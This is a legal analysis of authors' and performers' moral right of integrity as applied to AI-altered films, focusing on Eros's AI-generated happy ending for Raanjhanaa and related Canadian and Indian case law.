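# Authors' Right of Integrity and the AI Alteration of Finished Works

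## The right of integrity and the ways AI alters a finished work

The right of integrity is an author's right to object when someone distorts, mutilates or otherwise harmfully changes their work. Lawyers call it a moral right, along with the right to claim credit for a work. Moral rights belong to the author as a person, and in many countries the author keeps them after selling the copyright. Typical disputes have involved publishers who dropped chapters, owners who altered sculptures and broadcasters who cut programmes. Artificial intelligence has made such changes cheap. A studio can now give an old film a new ending without recalling the cast, and a viewer can do something similar at home.

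Copyright also gives authors economic rights to copy, adapt, show and sell a work, which they can transfer to someone else. Suppose a novelist sells the film rights in her book to a studio. She can no longer use her economic rights to stop the film. But if the studio turns her anti-war story into a celebration of war, she can still object, because the sale did not transfer her right of integrity.

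The *Guide to the Berne Convention*, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that administers copyright treaties, gives much the same example. A film needs different means of expression from a book, so a novelist cannot insist that the film-maker follow her text exactly, but she can demand that the film keep her plot and the main features of her characters where changing them would alter the nature of the book or its basic message.

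### Article 6bis of the Berne Convention

The main international rule on moral rights is Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty of 1886. Delegates added the article at Rome in 1928. Under the text that WIPO publishes, an author may claim authorship of a work and object to "any distortion, mutilation or other modification" of it, or to other "derogatory action" in relation to it, that "would be prejudicial to his honor or reputation".

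The right covers a broad range of acts, including cuts as well as additions. WIPO explains that a producer with permission to stage a play may not drop several scenes on his own authority. Negotiators added the words about derogatory action at Brussels in 1948 to make clear that someone can damage an author's reputation without distorting or modifying the work. The article does not specify who or what must make the change, so it seems to cover a machine's alteration as easily as an editor's, though the negotiators of 1928 and 1948 can hardly have had that in mind.

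Article 6bis covers a broad range of acts, but an author can object to a change only if it threatens their honour or reputation. WIPO calls this formula "very elastic" and accepts that it gives courts a good deal of latitude.

The moral rights exist independently of the economic rights and survive their transfer. WIPO explains that this rule protects authors from their own bad bargains, and that without it businesses might end up "turning the moral right into an immoral one". A waiver, unlike a transfer of economic rights, is an author's agreement, usually in a contract, not to enforce moral rights. Article 6bis does not mention waivers. Some national laws forbid them and others allow them.

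Since the Stockholm revision of 1967, moral rights must also continue after the author's death, at least until the economic rights expire, and each country decides who may exercise them. France makes them perpetual. Countries in the English legal tradition had protected authors mainly through defamation law, and a defamation claim normally ends when the person defamed dies. These countries won an exception that allows them to let some, but not all, moral rights lapse at the author's death.

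The law of the country where an author seeks protection determines what kind of lawsuit is available and what a court can order. A director whose altered film is released in three countries may therefore have a good claim in one and none in the others. Under Article 5 of the Convention, each country must also give foreign authors the rights it gives its own nationals.

### Two ways of judging harm

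To decide whether a change is harmful, a court can take the author's own view or ask what the public or experts in the field would think. WIPO leans towards the author's view. It gives the example of a hypothetical film version that adds a "slightly pornographic twist" to a novel to please part of the audience. One author might feel that the film had ruined a serious reputation, while another might feel that it adapted the book to a later age, and WIPO would leave that judgment to the author. Canadian courts began close to this position and then moved away from it.

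The starting point is the Ontario High Court of Justice's *Snow v. The Eaton Centre Ltd. et al* (1982). Michael Snow, a Canadian artist with an international reputation, made *Flight Stop*, a sculpture of 60 geese in flight that hung from the ceiling of a Toronto shopping centre. The centre tied red ribbons round the geese's necks for the 1982 Christmas season. Sophie Eastwood's 2015 case note for CIPIL, Cambridge University's centre for intellectual property law, reports that nobody had consulted Snow and that the marketing campaign also put the ribboned goose on posters and shopping bags. It adds that the managing director believed her job was to exploit the sculpture commercially, and that Snow had known this when he sold it.

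Snow compared the ribbons to earrings on the Venus de Milo, and three art experts supported him. A well-known artist testifying for the centre found the effect a "joyful Christmas statement" and thought no less of Snow for it. Justice O'Brien ordered the ribbons removed by 9 a.m. the following Monday. He refused to treat the claim like one for libel, and held that the test of prejudice involves "a certain subjective element or judgment on the part of the author", as long as the author reaches that judgment reasonably. Snow did not have to prove that anyone's opinion of him had fallen, and the support of his three experts showed that his view was reasonable.

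The ruling is a weak precedent. Snow had asked for an interlocutory injunction, an order that lasts until trial, and the judge wrote nine short paragraphs of reasons on a section that no court had interpreted before.

The Federal Court applied the same test more strictly in *Prise de parole v. Guérin* (1995). The publisher Guérin had put a long extract from Doric Germain's novel *La vengeance de l'orignal* into a school anthology, leaving out subplots and printing passages out of order. Germain had assigned his copyright to his own publisher, Prise de parole, but kept his moral rights, which Canadian law does not let an author assign. The court accepted that Guérin had substantially modified the novel and that Germain was shocked and distressed. It still rejected his integrity claim because the test also required support from public or expert opinion. No colleague or newspaper had mocked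 Germain, and he had heard no complaints. The court's reliance on the absence of any sign of damage to his reputation is in some tension with its holding that an author need not prove such damage. It did award the plaintiff $10,000 because of Guérin's conduct.

In *Thomson v. Afterlife Network* (2019), the court applied the stricter reading to a website that had copied about a million obituaries, by its own count, and sold flowers and "virtual candles" beside them. The applicant was mortified that people might think she was profiting from her father's death. The judge believed her and awarded $20 million in damages for copyright infringement, but found no breach of moral rights because nobody had offered objective evidence of harm to honour or reputation. The court still required such evidence in *Doan v. Canada* (2023), one of the later rulings collected in vLex's *Maltz v. Witterick, 2016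 FC 524* (2016).

Parliament has since made the law presume harm when someone modifies a painting, sculpture or engraving, so artists like Snow no longer have to prove it. Novelists and film-makers, whose works AI tools most readily rewrite, get no such presumption. If a studio replaces a bleak ending and audiences enjoy the result, the author may struggle to meet the outside test, because a court following *Prise de parole* would look for public or expert opinion that the change caused harm.

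### How AI changes a finished work

AI tools for altering finished works differ in what they change and in what happens to the version the author approved. Some are already in commercial use. The studio behind the Hindi film *Raanjhanaa*, for example, re-released it with an AI-generated happy ending.

| Change | How the software does it | What happens to the original |
|---|---|---|
| New ending | A video model generates new shots from frames of the film and written instructions, or alters existing shots | Survives, but the rights holder can withdraw it from sale |
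| Dubbing | Software translates the dialogue, speaks it in a synthetic voice, sometimes modelled on the actor's, and may redraw the lips to match | Usually remains available in the original language |
| Upscaling and colouring | A model predicts detail or colour that the old picture lacks | The old master survives; a streaming service may carry only the new version |
| Extending the frame | An image model paints in what might lie beyond the edges of the shot | Survives in its old shape |
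| Cutting and summarising | A model selects scenes or passages, or writes a shorter version in new words | Survives, though some of the audience never reaches it |
| Viewer's re-edit | A viewer uploads a clip or a text and describes the change wanted | Untouched, but altered copies can circulate beside it |

The ribbons in Snow's case hung on the only copy of his sculpture. AI tools normally work on a digital copy, so a defendant can argue that anyone who dislikes the new version can still watch the old one. Article 6bis contains no such defence, since it protects the work and not a particular copy. But the original's availability probably matters in assessing harm, because viewers who know that an ending is new, and can see the old one, are less likely to blame the director for it.

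An intact original may do the author little good if people read only an AI summary of it. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, observe that someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may feel no need to open the source, even when the chatbot links to it. They cite reports that AI services send fewer human visitors to the original pages than web searches do.

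It is also unclear whether a summary alters the author's work at all. In *Maltz v. Witterick*, documentary makers complained that a novel had distorted the story of their subject, a woman who hid Jewish families during the war. The court held that their copyright covered how they had told the story but not its facts, so distorting the facts did not breach their moral rights. A Canadian court would probably treat an AI summary that garbles a documentary in new words the same way. A shortened version that keeps the film's own scenes would be easier to challenge.

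### Four questions for every case

Disputes over these changes are about who counts as the author, what counts as harm, whether the author can waive the right, and who is responsible for the change.

Authorship is harder to determine for a film than for a novel. Indian law treats the producer as the author, American law normally the employer, and French law the director and writers, so the same person may have a right of integrity in France but not in India. The Berne Convention does little to resolve this difference because Article 14bis lets each country decide who owns the copyright in a film. Where a country counts contributors among the owners, the article prevents those who agreed to take part from objecting to dubbing or subtitles, unless their contract provides otherwise. This restriction does not apply to scriptwriters, composers of the film's music or the principal director unless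 national law extends it to them. Actors are not usually authors and depend on a separate performer's moral right where one exists.

Courts disagree about what counts as harm, as the Canadian cases show, and some kinds of AI change will be harder to judge than the ribbons were. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that an AI tool's alterations may even improve a work and still undermine the author's control over its expression. An author might resent that loss of control, but it is a weak claim under Article 6bis, which protects honour and reputation. An improvement would count only if it somehow embarrassed the author.

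A waiver often decides an integrity case before the parties argue about harm. In *Snow*, both sides accepted that the artist had not signed anything permitting changes. Many Canadian publishing contracts now include a standard waiver, and an author who has signed one may have no integrity claim. Much of Europe restricts waivers or does not allow them.

### Who answers for the change

An author might sue several parties, including the rights holder, which is the studio or publisher that owns the economic rights. If the studio alters a film, copyright's ordinary protections don't help the director, because the studio now holds the exclusive right to authorise adaptations. The director may have only the right of integrity and whatever the contract promises. If an outsider alters the film, the studio has both the economic claim and the money to pursue it. Christopher Nolan, president of the Directors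 Guild of America, has similarly said that protection is "down to the studios", as Film-News reported in *Christopher Nolan says studios must protect films from AI recreations*. This works for directors only as long as the studio objects to the same changes they do.

The user who typed the instruction is another possible defendant, and in the plainest sense the one who made the change. But users are numerous, hard to identify and rarely wealthy. A re-edit that someone watches alone can hardly damage an author's reputation, so a claim against the user becomes serious only when they publish it.

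The remaining candidates for responsibility are the AI companies. The provider trains the model, and the deployer uses it to alter works or sells a service that does. One company can be both. A deployer that dubs a film to order looks much like any other business that alters works, but a provider can argue that it chose neither the work nor the change. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* treats the situation as new because an AI tool may alter a work on its own initiative while someone is using it, in which case neither the user nor the company decided on the particular change. This makes it harder to say who is responsible, though someone may still be.

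*Who Owns the Output?* (2025) applies the argument to training. European Union directives harmonise only economic rights and leave moral rights to the member states. The paper argues that the exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works for automated analysis, therefore protects them only from economic claims, unless national law extends it to moral rights. A developer could then train a model lawfully and still face a moral-rights claim in a country such as France. This is a forecast of what courts may do, and it fits the right to credit better than the right of integrity, since training alone does not present an altered work to the public.

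Authors also have to find out that a company has used their work. Wührl and colleagues trace creators' protests largely to the industry's failure to disclose its data, which keeps creators from exercising their economic or moral rights. They add that OpenAI has argued against letting "less innovative" countries enforce their own laws on American companies. If governments accepted this argument, Article 6bis would lose much of its force against those companies, because its remedies all depend on national law.

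The remedies work better against some defendants than others. *Waszul, Wiseau, and Moral Rights on the Internet* lists those available in Canada: an injunction, damages, an account of the infringer's profits, and an order to return or destroy the infringing material. An injunction worked well against a single shopping centre over its sculpture of geese. It would do much less against a re-edited clip that thousands of people have already copied, so authors have a practical reason to sue the company whose software made the clip.

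## Raanjhanaa: a studio's AI-made happy ending

*Raanjhanaa* (2013) is a Hindi romance whose hero dies at the end. Kundan, a Hindu from Varanasi, spends his life in love with Zoya, a Muslim woman with political ambitions who loves another man. An assassin shoots him at a political rally, and he dies in hospital. Aanand L. Rai directed the film, Himanshu Sharma wrote it, and the Tamil star Dhanush played Kundan. The film cost about ₹36 crore (360 million rupees) and grossed about ₹95 crore, according to Open Magazine's *Lights…Camera… Prompt!*. Eros International, the studio that produced it, also released a Tamil dub that year, titled *Ambikapathy*.

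On 1 August 2025, Eros put *Ambikapathy* back in cinemas with Kundan alive at the end. *Raanjhanaa Reimagined* (Jain, 2025) describes this as perhaps the first known case of someone rewriting an Indian film after its release. Rai learned of the plan only about two weeks beforehand, when he and colleagues at his company, Colour Yellow Productions, saw posts about it on social media. The company's chief operating officer, Harini Lakshminarayan, told Open Magazine that they found out "completely by chance" and that Eros had not sought Rai's approval. Rai says he wrote to Eros about the plan (The Week, *Eros responds to Aanand L Rai's statement*), but the release went ahead.

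### How Eros made and sold the new ending

The new material runs three minutes, according to Open Magazine's *Raanjhanaa’s AI re-release ignites debate over creative rights*. Kundan wakes up in his hospital bed and smiles, in a sequence that The Hollywood Reporter India's *The AI Revolution Hollywood is Fearing is Already Here* describes as fully synthetic. The software seems to have changed other characters too. Vij and Ganesh report in *Lights, Camera Alter* that the actors' tear-streaked faces have become "eerie smiles".

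Eros said that a human creative team had directed the work and had used AI "only as an assistive tool", in a statement that Homegrown's *The Death Of Creative Autonomy?* quotes. Bollywood Hungama's *Raanjhanaa AI-ending row* reports the statement without naming the software or anyone on the team. Eros made the point to reassure people who feared that a machine had rewritten the film by itself, but it also means that Eros is responsible for the change and cannot blame the software, because its own team chose the ending.

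The studio also said that it had labelled the new version clearly. Upswing Entertainment, which handled the release in Tamil Nadu, announced the AI climax on social media, according to DT Next's *Dhanush’s Ambikapathy to re-release in TN with AI-altered climax*. The posters mentioned it as well, according to India Today NE's *Raanjhanaa’s AI-edited ending causes uproar*. Most people who bought a ticket probably knew that the ending was new. But Eros kept the old Tamil title, and clips of the ending spread widely on social media on the day of release, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *Dhanush Criticises Altered 'Raanjhanaa' Climax* (2025). Someone who saw only a clip could have watched Kundan wake up without seeing any label.

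Some fans celebrated online, one writing "My Kundan is alive", while many others attacked the studio. The Hollywood Reporter India says that a fair number of people went to see the re-release out of curiosity and that some said they preferred the happy ending. Nobody seems to have published box-office figures, so it is hard to tell whether the re-release made money. A court that asked what the public thought of Rai afterwards would probably find that some people liked the new ending and others blamed Eros for it, but that few blamed Rai.

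Pradeep Dwivedi, the Eros group's chief executive, called the new ending an "exploratory baby step" and said the company was "significantly evaluating" its library of more than 3,000 titles for similar treatment. By 2026 he sounded more cautious. He told The Hollywood Reporter India that Eros had learned the importance of transparency and communication, and that films were "emotional memories" as well as intellectual property, but he did not say that Eros would ask directors for permission next time.

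### What Rai, Dhanush and Eros said

Rai called the new version "artistic vandalism". In The Hollywood Reporter India's *Aanand L Rai On AI-Altered Ending of 'Raanjhanaa'*, an interview from before the release, he accepted that the intellectual property "legally belongs to" Eros and said he did not mind the company making more money from it, but he objected to the tampering. He said that an actor who knows his character will die plays the whole film with that knowledge. If so, the new ending also affected scenes that the software left alone, because the audience now watches them as the story of a man who recovers. Rai weakened his position by adding that he could have understood the change if audiences had rejected the original climax, which would make a film's protection depend on its popularity.

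Two days after the release, Dhanush said in a statement that the new ending had "stripped the film of its very soul" and that the people responsible had gone ahead "despite my clear objection". Eros replied that one of its representatives had discussed the revisions with Dhanush's team and had received no "formal objection" before the release, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *'Raanjhanaa': Eros Says 'No Formal Objection' Was Communicated By Dhanush's Team* (2025). Both accounts may be true, since Dhanush could have objected informally. Indian law does not require an actor to protest in advance, though Eros might cite the lack of a formal objection as a sign of consent.

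Eros claimed to be the sole financier and producer of *Raanjhanaa*, with control over its copyright, its moral rights and any version derived from it. Tabla reports that the studio also insisted Rai had waived his moral rights while the film was in development. Rai replied that the studio still needed his artistic consent. Eros presented the new ending as an optional extra, comparable to an anniversary edition or an alternate cut, and said the original remained widely available.

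Vij and Ganesh, who are law students, reject the comparison with director's cuts because those usually have the original makers' consent and use material that they shot and then left out. That is too generous to the film industry, since studios have often recut films over a director's protests. Senthil Nayagam, who runs a Chennai start-up called Muonium AI, told Jain that producers have always adapted films for foreign censors and other languages. This case differs because Eros did not need the actor. Someone recutting *Raanjhanaa* in 2013 could have removed Kundan's death, but to show him waking up they would have needed Dhanush on set or a convincing substitute. His refusal would have made the new ending much harder to produce.

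### The director is not an author

Section 57 of India's Copyright Act, 1957 gives moral rights to the author of a work, so Rai has to show that he is an author. Section 2(d)(v) names the producer as the author of a film, and section 2(uu) defines the producer as the person who takes the "initiative and responsibility" for making it. SpicyIP's *Raanjhanaa on the Big Screen (Again)* (2025), a post on an Indian intellectual property blog, concludes that Rai may feel wronged but that his legal claim is a "non-starter".

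The government's 2010 copyright bill would have made a film's principal director its joint author alongside the producer, but Parliament passed the bill in 2012 without that proposal. Vij and Ganesh give two reasons for the omission. Critics said that directors do not bear the producer's legal liability or financial risk, and that it would be unfair to choose one "principal director" when several people on a film have "director" in their titles. The second objection is weak, because film crews know that the action director is not the director, and British law already makes the principal director a joint author. The first is a reason for the producer to control the sale of the film, but not for the producer alone to hold a right that protects an author's honour. SpicyIP adds that the parliamentary committee considered only whether the change would dilute the producer's authorship, and ignored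 the director's creative stake.

The courts have not extended moral rights to directors. In *Ramesh Sippy v. Shaan Ranjeet Uttamsingh* (2013), the director of the Hindi film *Sholay* tried to stop a 3D version of it. The Bombay High Court held that the contracts between the parties governed their rights, leaving no room for the director to claim moral rights. In *Sartaj Singh Pannu v. Gurbani Media* (2015), the Delhi High Court acknowledged the director's contribution but said it could not grant him moral rights that the statute did not recognise. Vij and Ganesh end their article by imagining that Sippy finds *Sholay* in cinemas again, with AI used to bring its dead hero, Jai, back to life. On the reasoning of the 2013 ruling, he could not stop that version either.

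Madhavi Divan, a senior advocate who has written a book on media law, disagrees. In *Remake or rip-off*, a Bar and Bench column written soon after the re-release, she accepts that the producer is the film's author but argues that the director still has moral rights in it, because moral rights exist independently of copyright and survive its assignment. That is correct, but it only lets an author keep moral rights after selling the copyright, and Divan cites no Indian ruling that has given them to a director who was never the author.

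Divan also relies on *Amar Nath Sehgal v. Union of India*, in which the Delhi High Court used moral rights to protect a mural as part of the national heritage. She thinks the same reasoning would protect classic films such as *Pather Panchali* and *Mother India*. But Sehgal was plainly the mural's author, so his case does not show who may sue over a film. It might help if a court wanted to protect a famous film from its own producer, though *Raanjhanaa* would be an odd first case. Her constitutional argument could develop further. Indian courts have extended the fundamental rights to expression, dignity and self-determination, and a judge might interpret the Copyright Act in light of these rights. The Supreme Court could also disagree with the two High Courts. For now, though, SpicyIP's answer is the better statement of the law.

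SpicyIP's post is less convincing on harm. It calls Rai's objection tenuous because he has not alleged any damage to his reputation, only that the new version changes the tone and story he intended. But Rai was speaking to journalists. A lawyer drafting a claim would have said that audiences remember the film for its climax, that it carries Rai's name, and that Eros replaced the part that made him admired. A court would then have had an allegation of reputational harm to consider, though it might still have rejected it given the labelling and the availability of the original.

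A director might also rely on a promise. SpicyIP describes *Fox Star Studios v. Aparna Bhat* (2020), in which a lawyer wanted credit for her contribution to the film *Chhapaak*. The Delhi High Court ordered the film-makers to acknowledge her because they had promised to, and left the question of moral rights for later. Rai has not said that Eros promised to leave his ending alone.

### Could Rai's company count as a producer?

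Rai might have a stronger claim as a producer than as a director. India Today NE calls him the film's "director and co-producer". If his company shared the initiative and responsibility for making the film, it could argue that it was a joint author, with moral rights that Eros could not override.

Eros disputes this. After Dhanush implied that Rai had put his own money into securing him for the part, the studio called the remark "factually inaccurate and legally inconsequential" and said that Rai had made no private or independent investment in the film. But the definition in section 2(uu) does not mention money. A company that developed the script, hired the crew and took responsibility for the shoot could perhaps meet it without investing anything, though a judge would probably treat financial risk as strong evidence of who was responsible. A co-producer credit would not decide the matter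 either, since studios give such credits for many reasons. The outcome would depend on the original contracts and what each company did.

Even if the answer favoured Rai, his public statement that the intellectual property belongs to Eros would count against him. The author would probably be his company, which would have to show harm to its own honour or reputation. It is awkward for a company to make that claim, but no more awkward than for Eros, also a company, to say it owns the film's moral rights.

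### The screenwriter's separate right

Himanshu Sharma, the screenwriter, is in a better position than Rai. A script is a separate work from the film, and its author is the person who wrote it. Under section 13(4) of the Act, the copyright in a film does not affect the copyright in the works that went into it. Divan cites Justice Krishna Iyer's judgment in *Indian Performing Right Society v. EIM Pictures Association* on how this works for music. The producer owns the copyright in the film with its songs, but the composer can still assert rights in the music when a restaurant or radio station plays it on its own.

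Ownership of the script does not matter much here. Priyanka Khimani, a Mumbai entertainment lawyer, told The Hollywood Reporter India that Indian film contracts often treat the work as made for hire, which makes the studio the first owner of whatever the actor or director creates. If Sharma signed such a contract, Eros owns the copyright in his script. But the first owner and the author can be different people in Indian law, and section 57 protects the author. In Fenil and Bollywood's *The Raanjhanaa AI re-edit tangle* (2025), Khimani says that the writers and actors "may be on firmer legal ground" than the director, whose objection she considers more ethical than legal.

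Sharma would face two main difficulties. First, Krishna Iyer also called the producer "the master of his combination of artistic pieces", and Eros had used the script only as part of the film, so Sharma would have to argue that the altered film distorts the story he wrote. Under WIPO's guide, a novelist can object in this way when an adaptation changes the book's basic message, and it is hard to think of a plainer change to a tragedy than letting the hero live. Second, he would need to show harm to his honour or reputation, which is harder when some of the audience was delighted.

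### The actor's right under section 38B

The 2012 amendments that left out directors gave actors a moral right. Under section 38B, a performer can stop, or claim damages for, a distortion, mutilation or other modification of a performance that would harm the performer's reputation. The performer keeps this right even after assigning the other rights in the performance. Dhanush clearly counts as a performer, so unlike Rai, he has a right he could assert in court.

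Eros could argue first that it did not modify Dhanush's performance, because it left the original 2013 film unchanged and put a new scene that he never played into another version. I would not expect this to work on its own, because the re-release presents the old footage and the new scene as a single performance by him, and the new scene replaces the one in which Kundan dies.

Under the section's exception, cutting part of a performance to edit it or to fit a recording into a limited time does not count as harming the performer's reputation, and neither does a change required for purely technical reasons. The exception would cover a studio that trimmed Dhanush's death scene for television. Eros removed the scene and added a generated one in which his character survives, with no technical reason to do so, and the exception would hardly cover that change.

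Harm to reputation is the harder part of the claim to prove. Vij and Ganesh criticise section 38B because it protects an actor's reputation but not the integrity of the acting. Dhanush said that the new ending had ruined the film, which is different from saying that it had made people think less of him. He might have argued that viewers would take the synthetic smile for his own bad acting. The posters would have helped Eros to answer that, as would Dhanush's public statement that he had nothing to do with the new ending.

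Dhanush might also have relied on personality rights, which let well-known people control the commercial use of their name, face and voice. In *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures* (2024), the Bombay High Court protected a singer against companies whose AI tools imitated his voice. SpicyIP notes that Singh also raised moral rights, which the court has yet to address. The companies in that case had no agreement with Singh, whereas Eros had hired Dhanush to play Kundan. Khimani points out that a studio could say it was only modifying a character that belonged to the film. Eros does own Kundan, but Kundan has Dhanush's face, so the case would probably depend on whether his contract let the studio generate new footage of that face.

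### Does a written waiver hold?

Eros's reliance on a waiver is slightly odd, because if a director has no moral rights, Rai had nothing to waive. The clause matters only if Divan is right about directors or if Rai's company was a joint producer. Similar clauses would matter a great deal to Sharma and Dhanush, if they signed any. SpicyIP mentions waivers in the existing contracts but does not quote one.

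The Copyright Act neither allows nor forbids a waiver of moral rights. Since 2012, section 18 has prevented writers and composers from waiving their share of certain film royalties. One argument for allowing waivers of moral rights is that Parliament could have banned them in the same way and did not. However, section 57 protects authors even after they have assigned their copyright, and that protection would do little if the same contract could also waive it. The Sehgal ruling also supports forbidding waivers, because if moral rights protect the nation's culture too, an author should not be free to sign them away. An Indian court could reasonably go either way, and it might well accept a waiver of a specific change while refusing a blanket one.

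Many Indian film contracts are drafted as broadly as possible. Jain describes clauses that let the producer exploit a film in any "future mode", including modes not yet invented. Such a clause transfers economic rights but does not by itself waive moral rights. Section 18 also limits it, because an assignment does not cover a new medium or mode of exploitation unless it refers to that mode specifically. That limit probably would not have helped Sharma, because Eros used a new tool to make the ending but showed the result in cinemas, a long-established mode.

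### Did anyone sue over the ending?

Reports conflict on whether the dispute reached a court. Jain wrote on 22 August 2025 that Rai had indicated his intent to take legal action. Vij and Ganesh wrote that Rai and Dhanush had "set out to pursue legal remedies", but they name no court or case. The Hollywood Reporter India's long account in 2026 describes Rai's protests and his letters to industry bodies but mentions no lawsuit. Most likely neither man sued and no Indian judge has ruled on the new ending.

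Eros did sue over a different film, *Tere Ishk Mein*, another romance by Rai, Sharma and Dhanush. A teaser in July 2025 seemed to link it to *Raanjhanaa*, and Eros sent a legal notice on 25 July, a week before it released its altered *Ambikapathy*. The new film opened on 28 November. In January 2026 Eros went to the Bombay High Court and sought ₹84 crore in damages for copyright and trademark infringement and for passing off, which means misleading the public about a connection between two products. According to NDTV's *Eros Sues Aanand L Rai For Rs 84 Crore*, the defendants include Rai, his company Colour Yellow Media Entertainment, Sharma, the music company T-Series and Netflix's Indian business.

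In its suit, Eros says that the makers promoted *Tere Ishk Mein* as a "spiritual sequel", that the actor Mohammed Zeeshan Ayyub plays much the same character in both films, and that Dhanush's new role, Shankar, follows the emotional path of Kundan Shankar in *Raanjhanaa*. Rai dismissed the case as "nothing serious" in The Hollywood Reporter India's *Aanand L Rai Addresses ₹84 Crore Lawsuit Filed By Eros* (2026). Eros can consistently claim the right to change Kundan's story and to stop others from copying it, because an owner may both alter a work and prevent others from using it. But if Eros wins, Rai and Sharma will be unable to protect the character they created and will have to be careful about writing another like him.

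The two sides were already in a legal dispute. Eros had a case involving Colour Yellow Productions before the National Company Law Tribunal, which hears disputes about how companies are run. Eros denied that the re-release was a "strategic distraction" from that case. The dispute may explain some of the bitterness, and perhaps why nobody phoned Rai.

### Kochadaiiyaan and the limits of a consent clause

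The next AI project from the Eros library did reach a judge, but over an alleged debt unrelated to the AI changes. *Kochadaiiyaan* (2014), an animated film starring Rajinikanth, one of India's biggest stars, and directed by his daughter Soundarya, failed at the box office. In 2026 Eros announced a remastered version enhanced with AI, and the advertising company Ad Bureau asked the Madras High Court to stop it. Ad Bureau said it had put ₹10 crore into finishing the film in 2014, and that the defendants had agreed to pay back ₹20.40 crore but had not done so.

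Thyagarajan (2026) reports in *Madras High Court refuses to restrain release of AI-enhanced version* that Justice K. Kumaresh Babu dismissed the application on 31 July 2026. The judge would not block the release at that stage because Eros now held the rights to the film by assignment, and Ad Bureau had not asked for any order against Eros in its lawsuit. The order is less important than headlines about a court refusing to stop an AI-enhanced film suggest, because it concerned a debt and the court did not have to consider whether AI had distorted anyone's work.

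One detail of the order does matter for moral rights. Eros produced *Raanjhanaa*, so it could claim to be the film's legal author. Mediaone Global Entertainment produced *Kochadaiiyaan*, and Eros is only the assignee. Under section 57 an assignment does not transfer the author's moral rights, so Mediaone should still hold them. The same goes for any other film Eros bought and did not produce. A former producer may have little interest in objecting, particularly if it has already been paid.

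Rai wants directors to protect themselves by contract. He proposed that once a director and writer have locked a film, the producer should own it but should need their consent for any later change, whether made with AI, visual effects or future tools. According to The Hollywood Reporter India, he wrote to the trade bodies for India's producers and directors with the idea. Such a clause would give Indian directors a contractual right close to the statutory one in France, where nobody may change the final version of a film without the director's consent.

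Established directors might get the clause. Ashwth Nair, a lawyer who represents artists, told Jain that he already advises clients to refuse any use of AI in their work. Mukta Desai, another lawyer, expects contracts to keep favouring producers. India has no film union strong enough to insist on a standard term like the AI consent rules that Hollywood's actors won after their 2023 strike. A new clause also wouldn't protect the films that Eros already has.

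A consent clause might not survive a sale of the film, because a contract normally binds only the parties who signed it, while a moral right binds anyone who alters the work. If Soundarya Rajinikanth had obtained such a clause from Mediaone in 2014 and tried to enforce it today, Eros could reply that it had never agreed to the clause.

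## Sehgal and Bhandari: what Indian courts count as distortion

A writer in India who wants to stop an AI-made ending has to argue from cases that did not involve AI. The three most useful are Delhi High Court rulings in which a novelist objected to a film of her book, a sculptor sued the government for tearing down his mural, and an architect sued over the demolition of his exhibition halls. All three relied on section 57 of the Copyright Act, but Parliament rewrote the section after the novelist's case, so that ruling is weaker authority today than it appears.

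### Section 57, clause by clause

Subsection (1) gives the author the right to claim authorship, in clause (a), and the right of integrity, in clause (b), even after assigning the copyright. Clause (b) lets an author stop, or claim damages for, "any distortion, mutilation, modification or other act" in relation to the work if it would harm the author's honour or reputation. This condition closely follows Article 6bis of the Berne Convention. Because the test is whether the act "would be prejudicial", an author can sue before the altered work comes out.

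Section 57 has two exceptions. Programmers cannot use clause (b) against certain software adaptations that the Act permits elsewhere. More importantly for films, under an Explanation to the section, failing to display a work, or displaying it in a way the author dislikes, does not infringe these rights. A studio can therefore withdraw a film's original version without breaching section 57, but releasing an altered version may still breach it. Subsection (2) lets the author's legal representatives exercise the rights.

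The present wording comes from two amendments, recorded in the notes to the Act on India Code, the government's online collection of statutes. Under the original text, an author could object to any distortion, mutilation or other modification of the work, or to any other action that would harm the author's honour or reputation. On the natural reading, only an author complaining of an "other action" had to prove harm. In 1994 Parliament merged the two parts and applied the harm condition to both, with effect from 10 May 1995. It also limited the right of integrity to acts done before the copyright expired. Parliament removed that limit in 2012, so an author's heirs can now apparently object to the distortion of a work long out of copyright.

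### Mannu Bhandari and the film of her novel

On 21 April 1983 the well-known Hindi novelist Mannu Bhandari sold the film rights to *Aap Ka Bunty* to Kala Vikas Pictures for ₹15,001. The novel, about a boy whose parents have separated and found new partners, came out as a book in 1971 and sold more than 80,000 copies in Hindi. Her contract let the director make "certain modifications", in discussion with her, to make the novel suitable for a successful film. She thought the film, *Samay Ki Dhara*, mutilated her book, and she sued to stop its release. A trial judge refused a temporary order, and she appealed.

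In the Delhi High Court's *Mannu Bhandari vs Kala Vikas Pictures Pvt. Ltd. And Anr* (1986), Justice S.B. Wad held that section 57 overrides any conflicting term in an assignment. He therefore read the contract to allow only the changes needed to turn the novel into a film, made after discussion with Bhandari, and not distortion. He also held that she had not given up her rights by accepting the rest of her fee. An author fighting a blanket waiver would cite this ruling, though Bhandari's contract only permitted modifications and contained no waiver.

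Wad accepted that some changes are inevitable in an adaptation. A director may choose outdoor locations, create situations for songs and select which scenes to show. But the changes must not "mutilate or distort or completely modify the original theme and characters". He thought an author could object to a modification only if it was about as serious as a distortion or mutilation.

Wad applied this test less strictly than Bhandari wanted. In her novel the boy's father is a company manager, but the film made him a crooked builder who wins work by supplying women. Wad let that stand because the novel contained few details about the father's character. He also rejected her complaint that the film used sex to sell tickets, noting that the director had left out a bedroom scene from the novel. Unlike the trial judge, Wad had watched the film at a private screening. He ordered the producers to cut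 several lines of dialogue because they distorted the characters and the adaptation did not require them. He also told the producers to add the novel's title to the film's.

His ruling on the ending matters most for AI. The film ends with the boy's death, apparently unlike the novel, and shows the two families searching for him among the bodies in a morgue. Wad called the scene "too crude, brash and nauseating" and ordered the producers to cut the rows of corpses and the desperate search. But he allowed them to keep the death, because he doubted that sending the boy to a hostel or leaving his fate unknown would keep the novel's social problem open for viewers to discuss. A studio could cite this as proof that a new ending is not in itself a distortion.

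The trial judge had thought that the film could not hurt Bhandari's reputation, because only people who knew both the book and the film would notice the changes, and they would blame the film-makers. Wad disagreed. He thought that the public and her admirers would probably conclude that she had been tempted by film-industry money and had agreed to the changes. He found her fear reasonable without asking for surveys or expert witnesses, an approach closer to that of the judge in Michael Snow's case than to the later Canadian rulings. The old text probably did not require this finding, but it would help an author today, because Parliament has since required authors to show that a change would harm their honour or reputation.

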